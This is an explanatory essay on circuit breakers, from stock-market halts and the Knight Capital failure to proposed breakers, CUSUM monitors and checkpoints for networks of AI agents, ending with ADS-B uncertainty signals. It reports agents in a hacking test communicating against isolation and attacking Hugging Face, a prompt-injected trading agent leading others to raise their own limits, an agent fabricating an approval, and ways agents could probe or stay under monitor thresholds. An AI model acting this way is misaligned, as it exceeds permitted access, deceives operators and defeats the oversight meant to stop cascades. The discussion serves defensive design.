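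The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, but not proof. Stop logic trips just after a very steep fall, and a price that has fallen steeply without bad news is likely to recover anyway because the asset has become a bargain. A breaker that always trips near the bottom will therefore seem to cause recoveries even if it does nothing. May 6 was a single event, and separating the two explanations would require comparing it with similar crashes that had no pause.

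FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well on the day but could be too short after a big news event. This fits the stop-loss example. Five seconds may be plenty when buyers are merely slow to arrive, but it is no use when they have to work out what a bank failure means for share prices.

The pause also applied only to futures. In the stock market, some sell orders were filled at stub quotes, placeholder bids as low as a penny that nobody expects to use, and the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades. The market-wide breaker didn't trip because the Dow Jones index, which it measured, fell by 9%, and the thresholds at the time were 10%, 20% and 30%, according to HowStuffWorks' *What Causes Stock Market Trading to Halt?*. Regulators changed to the present thresholds in 2012, and a fall of the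 same size would probably trip today's breaker at 7%. Trading would then halt for 15 minutes, 180 times as long as CME's pause. Since prices fell and largely recovered within 36 minutes in 2010, a halt that long might have delayed the recovery as well as limited the fall.

For single stocks, the exchanges first tried a simpler rule that stopped trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% or more within the previous five. This rule reacted to large price moves, whereas limit up-limit down uses price bands to prevent trades at extreme prices. The SEC approved limit up-limit down on trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019. Under this system, a penny bid for a $40 stock is far outside the band, so nobody can sell at that price.

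### Knight Capital

Price moves trigger a market's circuit breakers, but the error may be inside one firm. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

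Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, had used a counter to detect when it had bought or sold enough. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

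When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

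The first warnings had arrived at 8:01 AM, an hour and a half before the opening. Other orders with the same flag, meant for early trading, caused an internal system to send 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails correctly described the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and no action depended on them. Staff generally didn't read them as they came in, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening.

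Knight's engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. With a kill switch, the engineers could have stopped the losses before they understood the cause.

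The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, was already in force and should have prevented this. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. A broker must have automatic controls that block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself above a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders with an erroneous price or size, including orders that add up to too much over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. These checks must run before an order reaches the market, because a trade is hard to undo. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

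Most of Knight's controls checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS, the router. Those orders were fine, but the error arose inside the router, and no control compared the orders leaving it with the ones that had entered. A price limit did cover the orders that the router sent, but it did not apply to orders received before the opening, which included the 212. Knight's compliance review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

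Knight had set a $2 million limit on the holding account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. If they grew at an even pace, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second, and a breaker set at $2 million would have tripped within the first second. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions build up at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from.

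The market's breakers were a poor substitute for a limit on Knight's own orders, because Knight spread its errors over 154 stocks. In 37 of them its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. In many others the effect was smaller, so a rule that reacts to a sharp move in a single stock had little to detect. Knight's loss was also less of a cascade than the flash crash, because a single program that had lost its counter was enough to cause it, without a chain of reactions among traders. A limit on the firm's own orders would have stopped it regardless of what other traders did.

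Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013), a small amount compared with the loss itself. Knight had already had a cheaper warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could make a similar mistake.

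### When a halt brings on the fall

The main theoretical objection to trading halts is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt, and so bring it about. Consider an investor who wants to sell some time today. If she waits and trading stops, she is stuck with her shares, which costs her c. If she sells at once in a nervous market, she gets a somewhat worse price than she could expect by waiting, which costs her s. With a probability p of a halt, she will sell now if

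p × c > s.

Suppose being stuck in a halt would cost an investor 3% of the value of her shares, and selling at once costs 0.5%. She sells as soon as she thinks the chance of a halt is above one in six. Her sale pushes the price a little closer to the threshold and makes a halt more likely. Another investor, who was waiting for the chance to reach one in four, may then sell too, so the breaker adds to the feedback loop it was meant to interrupt.

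Designers can influence both sides of the inequality. A shorter halt lowers c, and if the cost were 1% instead of 3%, the same investor would wait until the probability of a halt reached 50%. A more distant threshold lowers p. The spacing between thresholds matters for the same reason. If a market halted at a fall of 5% and closed for the day at 7%, it would reopen after the first halt only two percentage points from a much more costly closure, and anyone still wanting to sell would have reason to hurry. The American thresholds leave six percentage points between the first halt and the second, and the second lasts no longer than the first.

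China suspended a market-wide breaker in January 2016, soon after introducing it, and people often cite this as an example of the magnet effect. Such episodes are hard to interpret because selling often speeds up in a falling market anyway, so sales that accelerate just before a threshold may reflect fear of the halt or of the news. Comparing falls of equal size under different thresholds would be more informative. For example, a 6% fall in the index is close to triggering a halt under today's American rules but was not under the old ones, although falls that large are too rare for a quick answer.

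In single stocks, about 89% of limit states end without a trading pause. If traders always rushed to sell when a halt was near, most limit states would end in a pause, so this suggests that the magnet effect is not overwhelming, at least in the last few seconds before a halt. This is only weak evidence, because the selling that brought the price to the edge of its band may itself have been a rush to avoid a halt, and a five-minute pause in one stock threatens traders much less than a market-wide halt.

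### March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker had its hardest test at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when it halted trading four times in eight trading days. According to Moomoo, the S&P 500 fell by more than 7% on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time.

The index lost another 7% within days despite the halts. But the bad news came from outside the market and gave investors good reason to think that companies were worth less. A halt cannot remove that reason, but it can keep sellers who are reacting to one another from pushing prices lower than the news justifies. Nobody could directly observe how much of the selling was of that kind.

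The index did not reach the second threshold, at 13%, on any of the four days. This counts in favour of halts, because a strong magnet effect would be expected to cause an immediate plunge to that level when the market reopened. But a 13% fall in one day is extremely rare with or without a halt, so the four days are better evidence that the American breaker did no severe harm than that it stopped a cascade.

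### Coordination, reopening and the night session

A halt on one exchange may only move the selling to another. The SEC's slides show an increase in "liquidity replenishment points" between 2:00 and 2:30 PM on the day of the flash crash. At these points, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a stock whose price was moving fast, but other exchanges could continue to trade it. As with the ten servers that shared a load, the selling then falls on the remaining exchanges, which may have fewer buyers among them. Today's market-wide halts and price bands apply on every exchange at once, so sellers can't avoid them by moving to another exchange.

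Reopening is harder in a market than in software. One successful trade is even weaker evidence that a market has enough buyers than one successful test call is that a server has recovered. CME dealt with this by collecting new orders during its pause. If nobody could enter an order until the last second of a halt, people would have time to think, but trading would resume on much the same order book that had failed.

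Regulators recently had to settle both matters for trading at night. According to Walia's *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (2026), the rules for price bands did not change substantially in 2025, but in 2026 five exchanges had conditional approval to trade from 9 PM to 4 AM, with the first session scheduled for December 6. A few private trading systems already operate at night. By an SEC staff estimate in Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026), this trading is only about 0.9% of all share volume but grew by 359% in a year. With so few buyers and sellers, an order that would barely move a price at noon could move it a long way at night.

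The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued in August, sets temporary price bands for overnight trading. The bands are based on the official close and the last ordinary trade as of 7:45 PM, so they can reflect early-evening news. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and trades at $55 after good results, it can move between $40 and $66 all night. Low-priced stocks can move by a larger percentage, because for a stock that closes at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from its reference price. A stock at $10 can therefore fall by 30%.

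These bands are much looser than the 5% that applies to large companies during the day, and reaching one does not stop trading automatically. The exchange that lists the stock may call a halt if the bands are keeping the price from adjusting or if orders keep arriving outside them. A halted stock then stays closed for the rest of the night and reopens in a later session, when there are likely to be more buyers. But the wait hurts anyone who needs to sell, and the magnet effect should be strongest when a halt does this. Leaving the decision to the exchange may weaken the effect, since traders cannot calculate exactly when a halt will come. It also means that a person has to make the decision again, during the hours when the fewest people are watching.

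The order requires every venue that trades at night to enforce the same bands, so sellers cannot avoid them by switching venues. It is a first stage, and the exchanges are to collect data for a permanent version. They told the SEC in a letter that overnight trading could begin without the bands, although they expected both to start on the same day. The market-wide halts at 7%, 13% and 20% do not apply outside regular hours, so in a general sell-off overnight each stock would have only its own band.

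## What can trip a breaker for AI agents in time?

A stock exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it. AI agents that instruct and pay one another across companies have no such central point, and it is less clear which number to monitor. If a group of agents suddenly exchanges ten times as many messages, it may be stuck in a runaway loop or have received a lot of work.

One option is to build the missing gate. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that very capable AI may first appear as a network of specialised agents that pass work to each other, rather than as a single powerful model. It proposes that such agents trade in a controlled market whose links to the outside world people can monitor and close. The market would have circuit breakers that could trip when transactions between agents become much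 more frequent, when one group of agents takes an unusual share of the resources, or when agents start to produce new tools unusually fast.

The response would escalate in steps, from higher transaction costs and rate limits for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market to a pause of all non-essential activity. A fee can stop a cascade without a halt. If each message prompts 1.2 further messages on average (a loop gain of 1.2), and a fee makes agents drop a quarter of their replies, the loop gain falls to 0.9 and the burst dies out. This works only on agents that weigh costs. Knight Capital's order router would have kept sending orders whatever the fee. A rate limit works on such agents too, because it caps the number of messages they can send.

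After a halt, the breaker would pass the anomaly on for analysis, and full operation would resume only once someone had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. This is stricter than the half-open state of a software breaker, where one successful test call can be enough. It also makes each false trip more disruptive, because the market can't fully resume without a diagnosis even when nothing was wrong. Tomašev and colleagues name quantities to watch but set no thresholds for their breakers. They intend the framework for a future large-scale network of agents rather than for today's.

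### Other proposals, and a working controller

Chiodo and Müller think it may be necessary to require algorithms that interact with others to have a built-in automatic shutoff, or at least automatic dampening. This breaker would trip when an algorithm suddenly ran much faster or at a much larger scale than usual, or when its output changed abruptly, as when a self-driving car starts to swerve. They suggest that a limit of $1 million in trades per minute could have saved Knight. They estimate that Knight's faulty router traded about $29 million per minute, but the positions in the SEC's order imply at least $148 million per minute.

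But that limit would have been useless in practice, because normal trading would have tripped the breaker every morning until someone removed it. Knight handled about a tenth of American share trading, and a trading day has 390 minutes, so Knight would have exceeded $1 million a minute on any day when more than $3.9 billion of American shares changed hands. Many times that amount changes hands on an ordinary day. Unexplained positions are much better to watch than total trades, because they are normally close to zero.

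The security organisation OWASP lists cascading failures as ASI08, one of ten risks for AI agents. In the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe ASI08 as false signals that "cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact". They say the list responds to real incidents, and they name an example for six of the ten risks, but not for ASI08.

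Henderson and Nagpal's public draft of the item, *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, recommends watching for commands that spread unusually fast, and throttling or pausing the agents when they appear. It also recommends a checkpoint wherever one agent hands work to another agent or to a tool. The checkpoint tests whether the output makes sense, serves the original goal and complies with policy before anything downstream uses it. The draft calls these checkpoints circuit breakers, although a checkpoint blocks a single message and leaves the rest of the system running. Developers should test both safeguards before deployment by deliberately introducing faults and observing how far they spread.

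Meta has published the design of a controller that responds to problems in graded steps. Its normal state is "maintaining". As a problem worsens, it moves to "conserving" and then to "pausing", and it can move back down when the system recovers. If a systemic fault repeats, the controller enters a further state, "diagnosing", which it can't leave by itself. The automatic loop stops and a person takes over, so the system doesn't use up its budget on more retries.

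That last state is the most useful part of the design. In October 2025, AWS's health checks kept removing and restoring the same equipment because the system treated repeated failures the same as the first one. Meta's controller acts as a circuit breaker until there is evidence that recovery isn't working, then acts as a kill switch. A person then has to be available, and a fault that recurs at night may stop work for hours, which is reasonable if the work can wait.

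### How much a delay costs

A disturbance that doubles every two seconds will have doubled five times, to 32 times its original size, when a ten-second breaker acts. If a person responds in a minute, which would be very quick, it will have doubled 30 times, to about a billion times its original size, unless it has already run out of things to affect. Even if the person responds in 30 seconds, it will be about 33,000 times its original size.

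The doubling time matters more than the breaker's speed. If the disturbance doubled every ten minutes, a person who responded after an hour would find it 64 times as large, only twice the size it reaches before the ten-second breaker acts in the fast case. Designers can gain as much by slowing the agents down as by detecting trouble sooner. For example, a rule that agents may act on each other's messages only once every 30 seconds would slow every loop that runs through those messages. It would also slow the agents' ordinary work, and speed is often the reason for using them.

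People took days to respond when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from July 11 to 13, 2026, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

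OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it started. The timeline suggests that no automatic halt stopped the group during that time, though it doesn't show whether a halt failed or nobody had built one. Choosing a threshold for a breaker would have been easy, because isolated agents should exchange no messages. A limit of ten would have caused hardly any false trips and prevented the other 69,990 messages. But the breaker would have had to monitor the board the agents used, which nobody had approved.

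### Adding up small deviations

Most groups of agents do exchange messages, and their traffic varies. A breaker that trips on any single high reading will either miss slow growth or trip on every busy moment. The British statistician E. S. Page published a better rule in 1954, known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed their normal level:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k).

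Here x_t is the latest reading, μ is the normal level, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The breaker trips when the total S exceeds a limit h. Quiet periods reduce the total, but never below zero, so a week of low readings from a group of agents can't offset a later surge.

Suppose a group normally sends 100 messages a second, and its breaker has an allowance of 20 and a limit of 200. If traffic rises to 130 and stays there, each second adds 10 to the total, and the breaker trips after 21 seconds. A simple threshold of 150 would never trip. Suppose instead that the disturbance starts as one extra message a second and doubles every two seconds. The total stays at zero for the first eight seconds because the disturbance is within the allowance. The breaker trips at 14 seconds, when there are 128 extra messages a second. Because the growth is exponential, a limit ten times as high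 would delay the trip by only five seconds, to 19 seconds, but by then there would be 724 extra messages a second.

The higher limit results in fewer false trips. The table gives the usual approximation for readings that are taken once a second and vary independently around a normal level, following a bell curve. The limit is in standard deviations, a measure of the usual variation. The allowance is half a standard deviation, and the delay is for a lasting rise of one standard deviation.

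| Limit h | Average delay | False trips, one agent | False trips, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 seconds | one every 16 minutes | about 11 a second |
| 10 | 20 seconds | one every 39 hours | one every 14 seconds |
| 15 | 30 seconds | one every 8 months | one every 35 minutes |
| 20 | 40 seconds | one every 99 years | one every 3.6 days |

Each increase of 5 in the limit adds about ten seconds of delay and makes false trips roughly 150 times rarer. That is a good trade-off, but a large number of agents quickly offsets the reduction in false trips. The real trade-off is also worse than the table shows, because agents' traffic comes in bursts rather than following a bell curve, and bursts raise the total even when there is no cascade.

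Any other rule has the same problem. If a breaker checks each of 10,000 agents once a minute, it makes 14.4 million checks a day, and a false-alarm rate of one in a million produces about 14 false trips a day. With one real cascade a month, investigators would see about 430 false trips for each real one, and would soon start resetting the breaker without investigating.

A designer could instead require two agents to raise an alarm in the same minute. This would reduce false trips to about one every two weeks if the alarms were independent. But many agents run on the same language model, and an update to that model may change all of their behaviour at once. Their false alarms would then arrive together, and requiring a second alarm would not filter them out.

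This is a strong reason for graded responses like those of Tomašev and colleagues. Fourteen short slowdowns a day, each affecting one agent in 10,000, would hardly bother anyone, so the first step can have a low limit, while a pause of the whole network needs a much higher one.

### How errors spread among agents

A breaker may have seconds or hours to trip, depending on how readily agents pass on one another's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team in 260 configurations. The comparison used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and covered six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. Every configuration had the same tools and prompts and a comparable computing budget.

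Agents in the "independent" teams worked alone, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. The "centralised" teams had an orchestrator, an agent that assigned work to the others and reviewed their results. Agents in the "decentralised" teams debated with one another, and the "hybrid" teams had both an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents.

| Design | Error amplification in the work record | Extra computing compared with one agent |
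|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | none |
| Independent | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 263% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 515% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 285% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 figure from the agents' work records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that teams gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. When the researchers compared failure rates directly, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Independent teams, for instance, failed in 63.0% of tasks and single agents in 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification didn't significantly predict how well a team performed.

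The experiment is also better evidence about checking for mistakes than about how they spread. Independent agents never communicate, so one agent's mistake can't spread to another. Their mistakes reached the final answer because nothing checked for them. Adding an orchestrator to check the work helped, but not on every task. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis, where the parts of the job are separate, and 50.3% worse on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. In the planning tasks, three agents often divided up work that a single agent could finish in three moves.

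A simple model explains why a checker helps. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents with separate subtasks, each of which goes wrong with probability p. The whole job fails if any mistake survives. If nobody checks, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is at most n times the failure rate of one agent. If a central checker catches a share d of the mistakes, p becomes p(1 − d). With ten agents and p at 5%, the job fails 40% of the time without a checker and 12% of the time with one that catches three quarters of the mistakes.

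The paper compares this model with the amplification factors of 17.2 and 4.4 from Kim and colleagues. The ratio of the two factors, 3.9, would fit a checker that catches about three quarters of errors, but this agreement is probably a coincidence. In the model, amplification cannot exceed the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues' teams had at most four. A factor of 17.2 is therefore impossible in the model, so the two works must be measuring different things.

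Checks at every handoff can do more than one check at the end, because they lower R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Suppose three agents read each wrong message and each has a 60% chance of acting on it. R is then 1.8 and the error spreads. If a checkpoint stops half of the wrong messages, R falls to 0.9, and the chain ends after ten failures on average. Stopping more than about 44% of them would bring R below 1, so even a mediocre checkpoint can end a cascade if it is used at every handoff.

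Two problems undermine this arithmetic. The first is that checkpoints also reject good work. With a false-rejection rate of 1% at each of 20 handoffs, about 18% of faultless tasks would be wrongly stopped at least once. The second is that the checker may share the agents' blind spots, especially if it runs on the same model, and a second identical checker will then catch little that the first one missed. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a 2026 position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected hardly any errors, while small models kept more of their independence. The paper attributes this to more capable models giving more persuasive reasons, so that other agents defer to them more readily. Because a position paper argues for a view, the finding needs confirmation elsewhere, but it is a reason not to expect better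 models to solve the problem by themselves.

### When the wrong answer looks like a success

A software breaker counts errors, which works because failing servers time out or return error codes. But a language model that is wrong usually returns a well-written answer on time. In Henderson and Nagpal's example, a planning agent makes up the claim that "Finance approved mass refunds" and tells another agent to carry them out. If that agent then issues 5,000 refunds, the payment system reports 5,000 successes. The breaker counts no errors from the refunds, and the overall error rate may even fall because successful refunds now make up a larger share of the calls.

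If the shop normally issues 50 refunds a day, a breaker on the number of refunds would trip on a large jump, but not if a planner wrongly approved 10 extra refunds each day, because that is within the normal variation. A checkpoint that only reads the message would also miss the error, because the sentence about the finance department is plausible. Adding a second language model helps little if it reads the same message and accepts it. The checkpoint has to look up the approval in the finance department's own records.

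The draft therefore proposes that a separate policy engine should verify a plan before another agent can execute it, and that a second agent should approve critical decisions. Both checks help most when the checker has evidence that the planner didn't supply. Collecting that evidence takes more time and resources, so it makes sense for a mass refund but is excessive for a weather report.

A cascade can also change the limits that a breaker relies on. In a hypothetical attack from the same draft, a trading firm uses one agent to analyse the market, one to assess risk, one to approve positions and one to trade. An attacker hides instructions in a news feed, and the market agent follows them and reports false market sentiment. Based on this report, the risk agent raises the position limits, and the other agents then approve and make larger trades. The firm's compliance monitoring detects nothing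 wrong because every trade is within the new limits.

This would defeat even an ideal CUSUM breaker if the agents could change μ or h. The limits that protect a firm from its agents therefore have to be ones the agents can't change themselves. Any change has to go through a person, or at least through a system that doesn't read the same news. But fixed limits go out of date. A growing business will exceed last year's normal level on an ordinary day, so somebody has to raise the limit before false trips become a nuisance.

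### Who may stop other people's agents

If all the agents belong to one company, it can decide who may halt them. This is harder when the agents belong to different companies. For example, a shop's purchasing agent might order from a manufacturer's sales agent, which books lorries through a transport company's agent. If the shop notices that the orders are growing absurdly large, its breaker can stop its own purchasing agent and refuse further messages, which is enough to break a loop that runs through the shop. But the shop can't stop the manufacturer from buying materials for the orders already placed.

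Tomašev and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving the market an operator with authority over every participant. Each agent would need an unforgeable identity tied to a legally identified owner, so the operator would know whom it was stopping. Authorised overseers could interrupt any agent, and automated systems might need this power too, because people are too slow. But like a single stock exchange in 2010, the operator could not halt trading outside its own market, and owners who dislike halts would have a reason to take their agents elsewhere.

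Without an operator, the participants could agree on a shared halt. If any of 20 companies can trigger it, and each has one false trip a month, everyone stops 240 times a year. If a majority has to agree, false trips become rare, but 11 companies have to notice the problem before the halt begins. A compromise is to let any company trigger a short, automatic slowdown but require wider agreement for a full pause. Resetting the breaker is a separate problem, because the company that tripped it may be the only one that knows why, and the others lose money every minute it investigates. A time limit on each company's halt would protect the others, but it would also let traffic resume even if no one had found the fault.

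European law covers the simpler case, in which a person stops the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to intervene, or to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (2026).

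The article requires that a person be able to stop a single system, but it doesn't require a breaker that acts within seconds. It also gives the shop no right to stop the manufacturer's system. Many agents, probably including one that orders office supplies, will fall outside the high-risk category. Companies that want a joint halt will therefore have to write it into their contracts.

### What a halt leaves half-finished

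The AI Act's wording about a safe state can be hard to satisfy. A halted web request does little harm, because the user can send it again. An agent that stops in the middle of a task may have paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel, or removed a customer's records from one database without adding them to another. Database transactions solve part of this problem by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Transactions can't undo a payment to another company or an e-mail that someone has already read.

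Delegation makes the problem larger. If an agent gives parts of its task to three others, and each of these does the same, 13 agents are running. Stopping only the first leaves 12 running, with nobody waiting for their results. Tomašev and colleagues want a system that reliably tracks every process an agent has started or delegated, so that an interruption can reach them all. They also ask for procedures that let work resume safely if the interruption proves unwarranted.

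A halt doesn't clear an agent's memory either. Henderson and Nagpal warn that agents may have saved plans or goals based on bad information, and that these can carry the error into later sessions even after someone has corrected the original data. The refund planner, for example, might restart, find "continue approved refunds" in its notes, and carry on. The draft recommends keeping earlier versions of the memory so operators can restore one from before the error. Doing so also discards whatever the agent has learned since, and operators have to know when the error began.

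Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity from a full pause, presumably because some work is more dangerous to stop than to continue. Someone has to decide in advance what is essential. An agent that manages a hospital's medicine supplies would qualify, but it may depend on an ordinary delivery agent that doesn't. Every exemption also leaves a route for a cascade to continue.

For a single task, it is often better to stop at the next safe point. The travel agent would finish booking the hotel or cancel the flight before halting. But if this takes 20 seconds, a disturbance that doubles every two seconds grows about another thousandfold. A breaker might therefore block new tasks immediately while letting current ones reach a safe point, provided they can't start further work.

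### Tripping a breaker on purpose

A breaker gives anyone who can trip it the power to stop the system. In the earlier CUSUM example, 221 extra messages within one second would halt a group that normally sends 100. An outsider who can send the group messages can do this with almost no effort and repeat it after each reset. If the limit were raised to 2,000, the outsider would need to send 2,021 messages, which is hardly more difficult for a computer.

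The attacker may not need many messages. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a hypothetical group of agents that defends a company's network. One agent mistakes harmless traffic for the start of a coordinated attack, either because it has hallucinated the threat or because someone has planted a false alert. The other agents accept the alert and automatically cut off parts of the network and shut down services, so the defences cause the entire outage. The halts themselves form the cascade, because each agent treats the previous agent's alarm as evidence of an attack.

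A breaker should therefore trip on signals that are hard to fake. Confirmation from a second source helps if that source observes the network itself, but not if it reads the first agent's alert. Counting messages separately for each sender lets the breaker slow the attacker instead of the whole group, unless the attacker uses many identities. The verified identities that Tomašev and colleagues propose would make that harder. They also suggest that agents deposit money before high-consequence tasks and lose it if they behave maliciously. This rule could extend to agents that cause halts on purpose.

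They would also hide the details of the monitoring system from the agents, so that agents can't tailor their behavior to its rules. Hidden thresholds could also weaken the magnet effect. But secrecy makes the breaker harder for outsiders to examine, and capable agents may discover a threshold by testing how much activity the breaker allows.

An attacker who discovers the allowance can also stay below it. With an allowance of 20, a group could send 19 extra messages every second, or about 1.6 million a day, without adding to the total, so the breaker would never trip.

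## What should one system tell the next about its uncertainty?

A circuit breaker detects trouble from outside, by counting messages, errors or trades. The system that produced an output often has better information, because it can measure how weak its input was before anything goes wrong downstream. Aircraft already pass on this kind of information through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). Each aircraft works out its own position, usually from GPS satellites, and broadcasts it to controllers and other aircraft, along with several meta-signals about how reliable that position is. According to *Jammer on the Horizon*, more than 94% of commercial air traffic in Europe and the United States uses ADS-B.

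The American rule, in eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, sets a minimum standard for each:

| Field | What it describes | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| NACp | accuracy of the reported position | better than 0.05 nautical miles (93 m) |
| NACv | accuracy of the reported velocity | better than 10 m per second |
| NIC | radius around the reported position that should contain the aircraft | under 0.2 nautical miles (370 m) |
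| SIL | probability that the aircraft is outside that radius | at most 1 in 10 million, per flight hour or per sample |
| SDA | probability that a malfunction makes the aircraft send false or misleading information | at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

NACp gives a radius around the reported position that contains the aircraft's true position 95% of the time, according to workshop slides from UNOOSA (2021), the United Nations' space office. The NIC gives a wider radius that the aircraft should almost never be outside, and the SIL gives the probability that it is. Software that draws aircraft on a map can use the NACp alone, but software that prevents collisions also needs the NIC and SIL.

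The labels can lag behind the positions. An aircraft in flight must broadcast its position at least once a second, but it has 12 seconds to broadcast a change in its NIC and 10 seconds to broadcast a change in the other fields. In 12 seconds, an airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers three kilometres and may broadcast about a dozen positions with an outdated label.

Receivers act on these fields by comparing them with a threshold. The aircraft sends its NIC as a category number, with larger numbers for smaller radii. Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft from satellites, describes the usual test in *GPS Anomaly Trends* (2025). A category of 7 or more on the European version of the scale, which means a radius under 0.6 nautical miles, counts as a sign of good GPS reception. Other uses need other thresholds. MITRE, an American research organisation, found that a NIC of 6 near airports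 and 5 between them seemed adequate for keeping aircraft apart, even with reasonable worst-case faults. The sender doesn't need these thresholds, because each receiver applies its own to the same report.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also limits what receivers may do with the information. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval for ADS-B In Systems and Applications* (2012), guidance for installers of cockpit displays that show nearby traffic, says pilots should not manoeuvre solely because the display shows traffic or doesn't. For nearly all uses, it classes loss of the display as a minor failure and misleading information on it as a major one. That ranking is a good reason to let any system withhold an output it cannot support, provided the receiver can manage without it.

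### A small radius around the wrong place

Uncertainty signals work well when the sender's own measurements reveal the problem, as they do when a jammer drowns out GPS signals. *Locating GNSS Interference Sources using ADS-B with Non-linear Least Squares* shows that aircraft near Denver's airport normally report a Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) of 7 or more, and that the number falls during interference. The drop is reliable enough for researchers to use passing aircraft as jammer detectors.

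Spoofing is harder to detect because the attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals that look genuine. The receiver accepts them and passes a false position, altitude, date and time to other systems on the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Spoofing*. Aireon's *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation* (2026) cites an industry count of more than 41,000 spoofed flights in July and August 2024. The report behind that count, by the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), calls the effect on flight safety "extremely significant". Spoofing sometimes lowers the NIC too. But the receiver calculates its integrity radius from the counterfeit signals it has accepted, so it may broadcast a small radius around a false position.

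Fixing this requires independent evidence, not better calculations by the sender. Frontier SI (2026), in work to which Aireon contributed, describes one method in which satellites record when an aircraft's broadcasts reach them, and software computes its position from those times without using GPS on board. A large gap between the computed and reported positions suggests spoofing. Such a check would also help against fabricated broadcasts. ADS-B messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could announce an imaginary aircraft with an excellent NIC.

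Language models have the same weakness. The planning agent that made up an approval from the finance department might well attach a confidence of 95% to it. The number would make the message more dangerous, because a receiver that relied on the number would skip the check.

### What "80%" has to mean

Confidence figures are useful only if they match what happens. A system is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a probability p, a share p are right. Formally, if P̂ is the stated probability and Y = 1 means that the answer is right,

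P(Y = 1 | P̂ = p) = p for every p that the system states.

To measure how far a system departs from this, an evaluator sorts its answers into bins by stated confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error:

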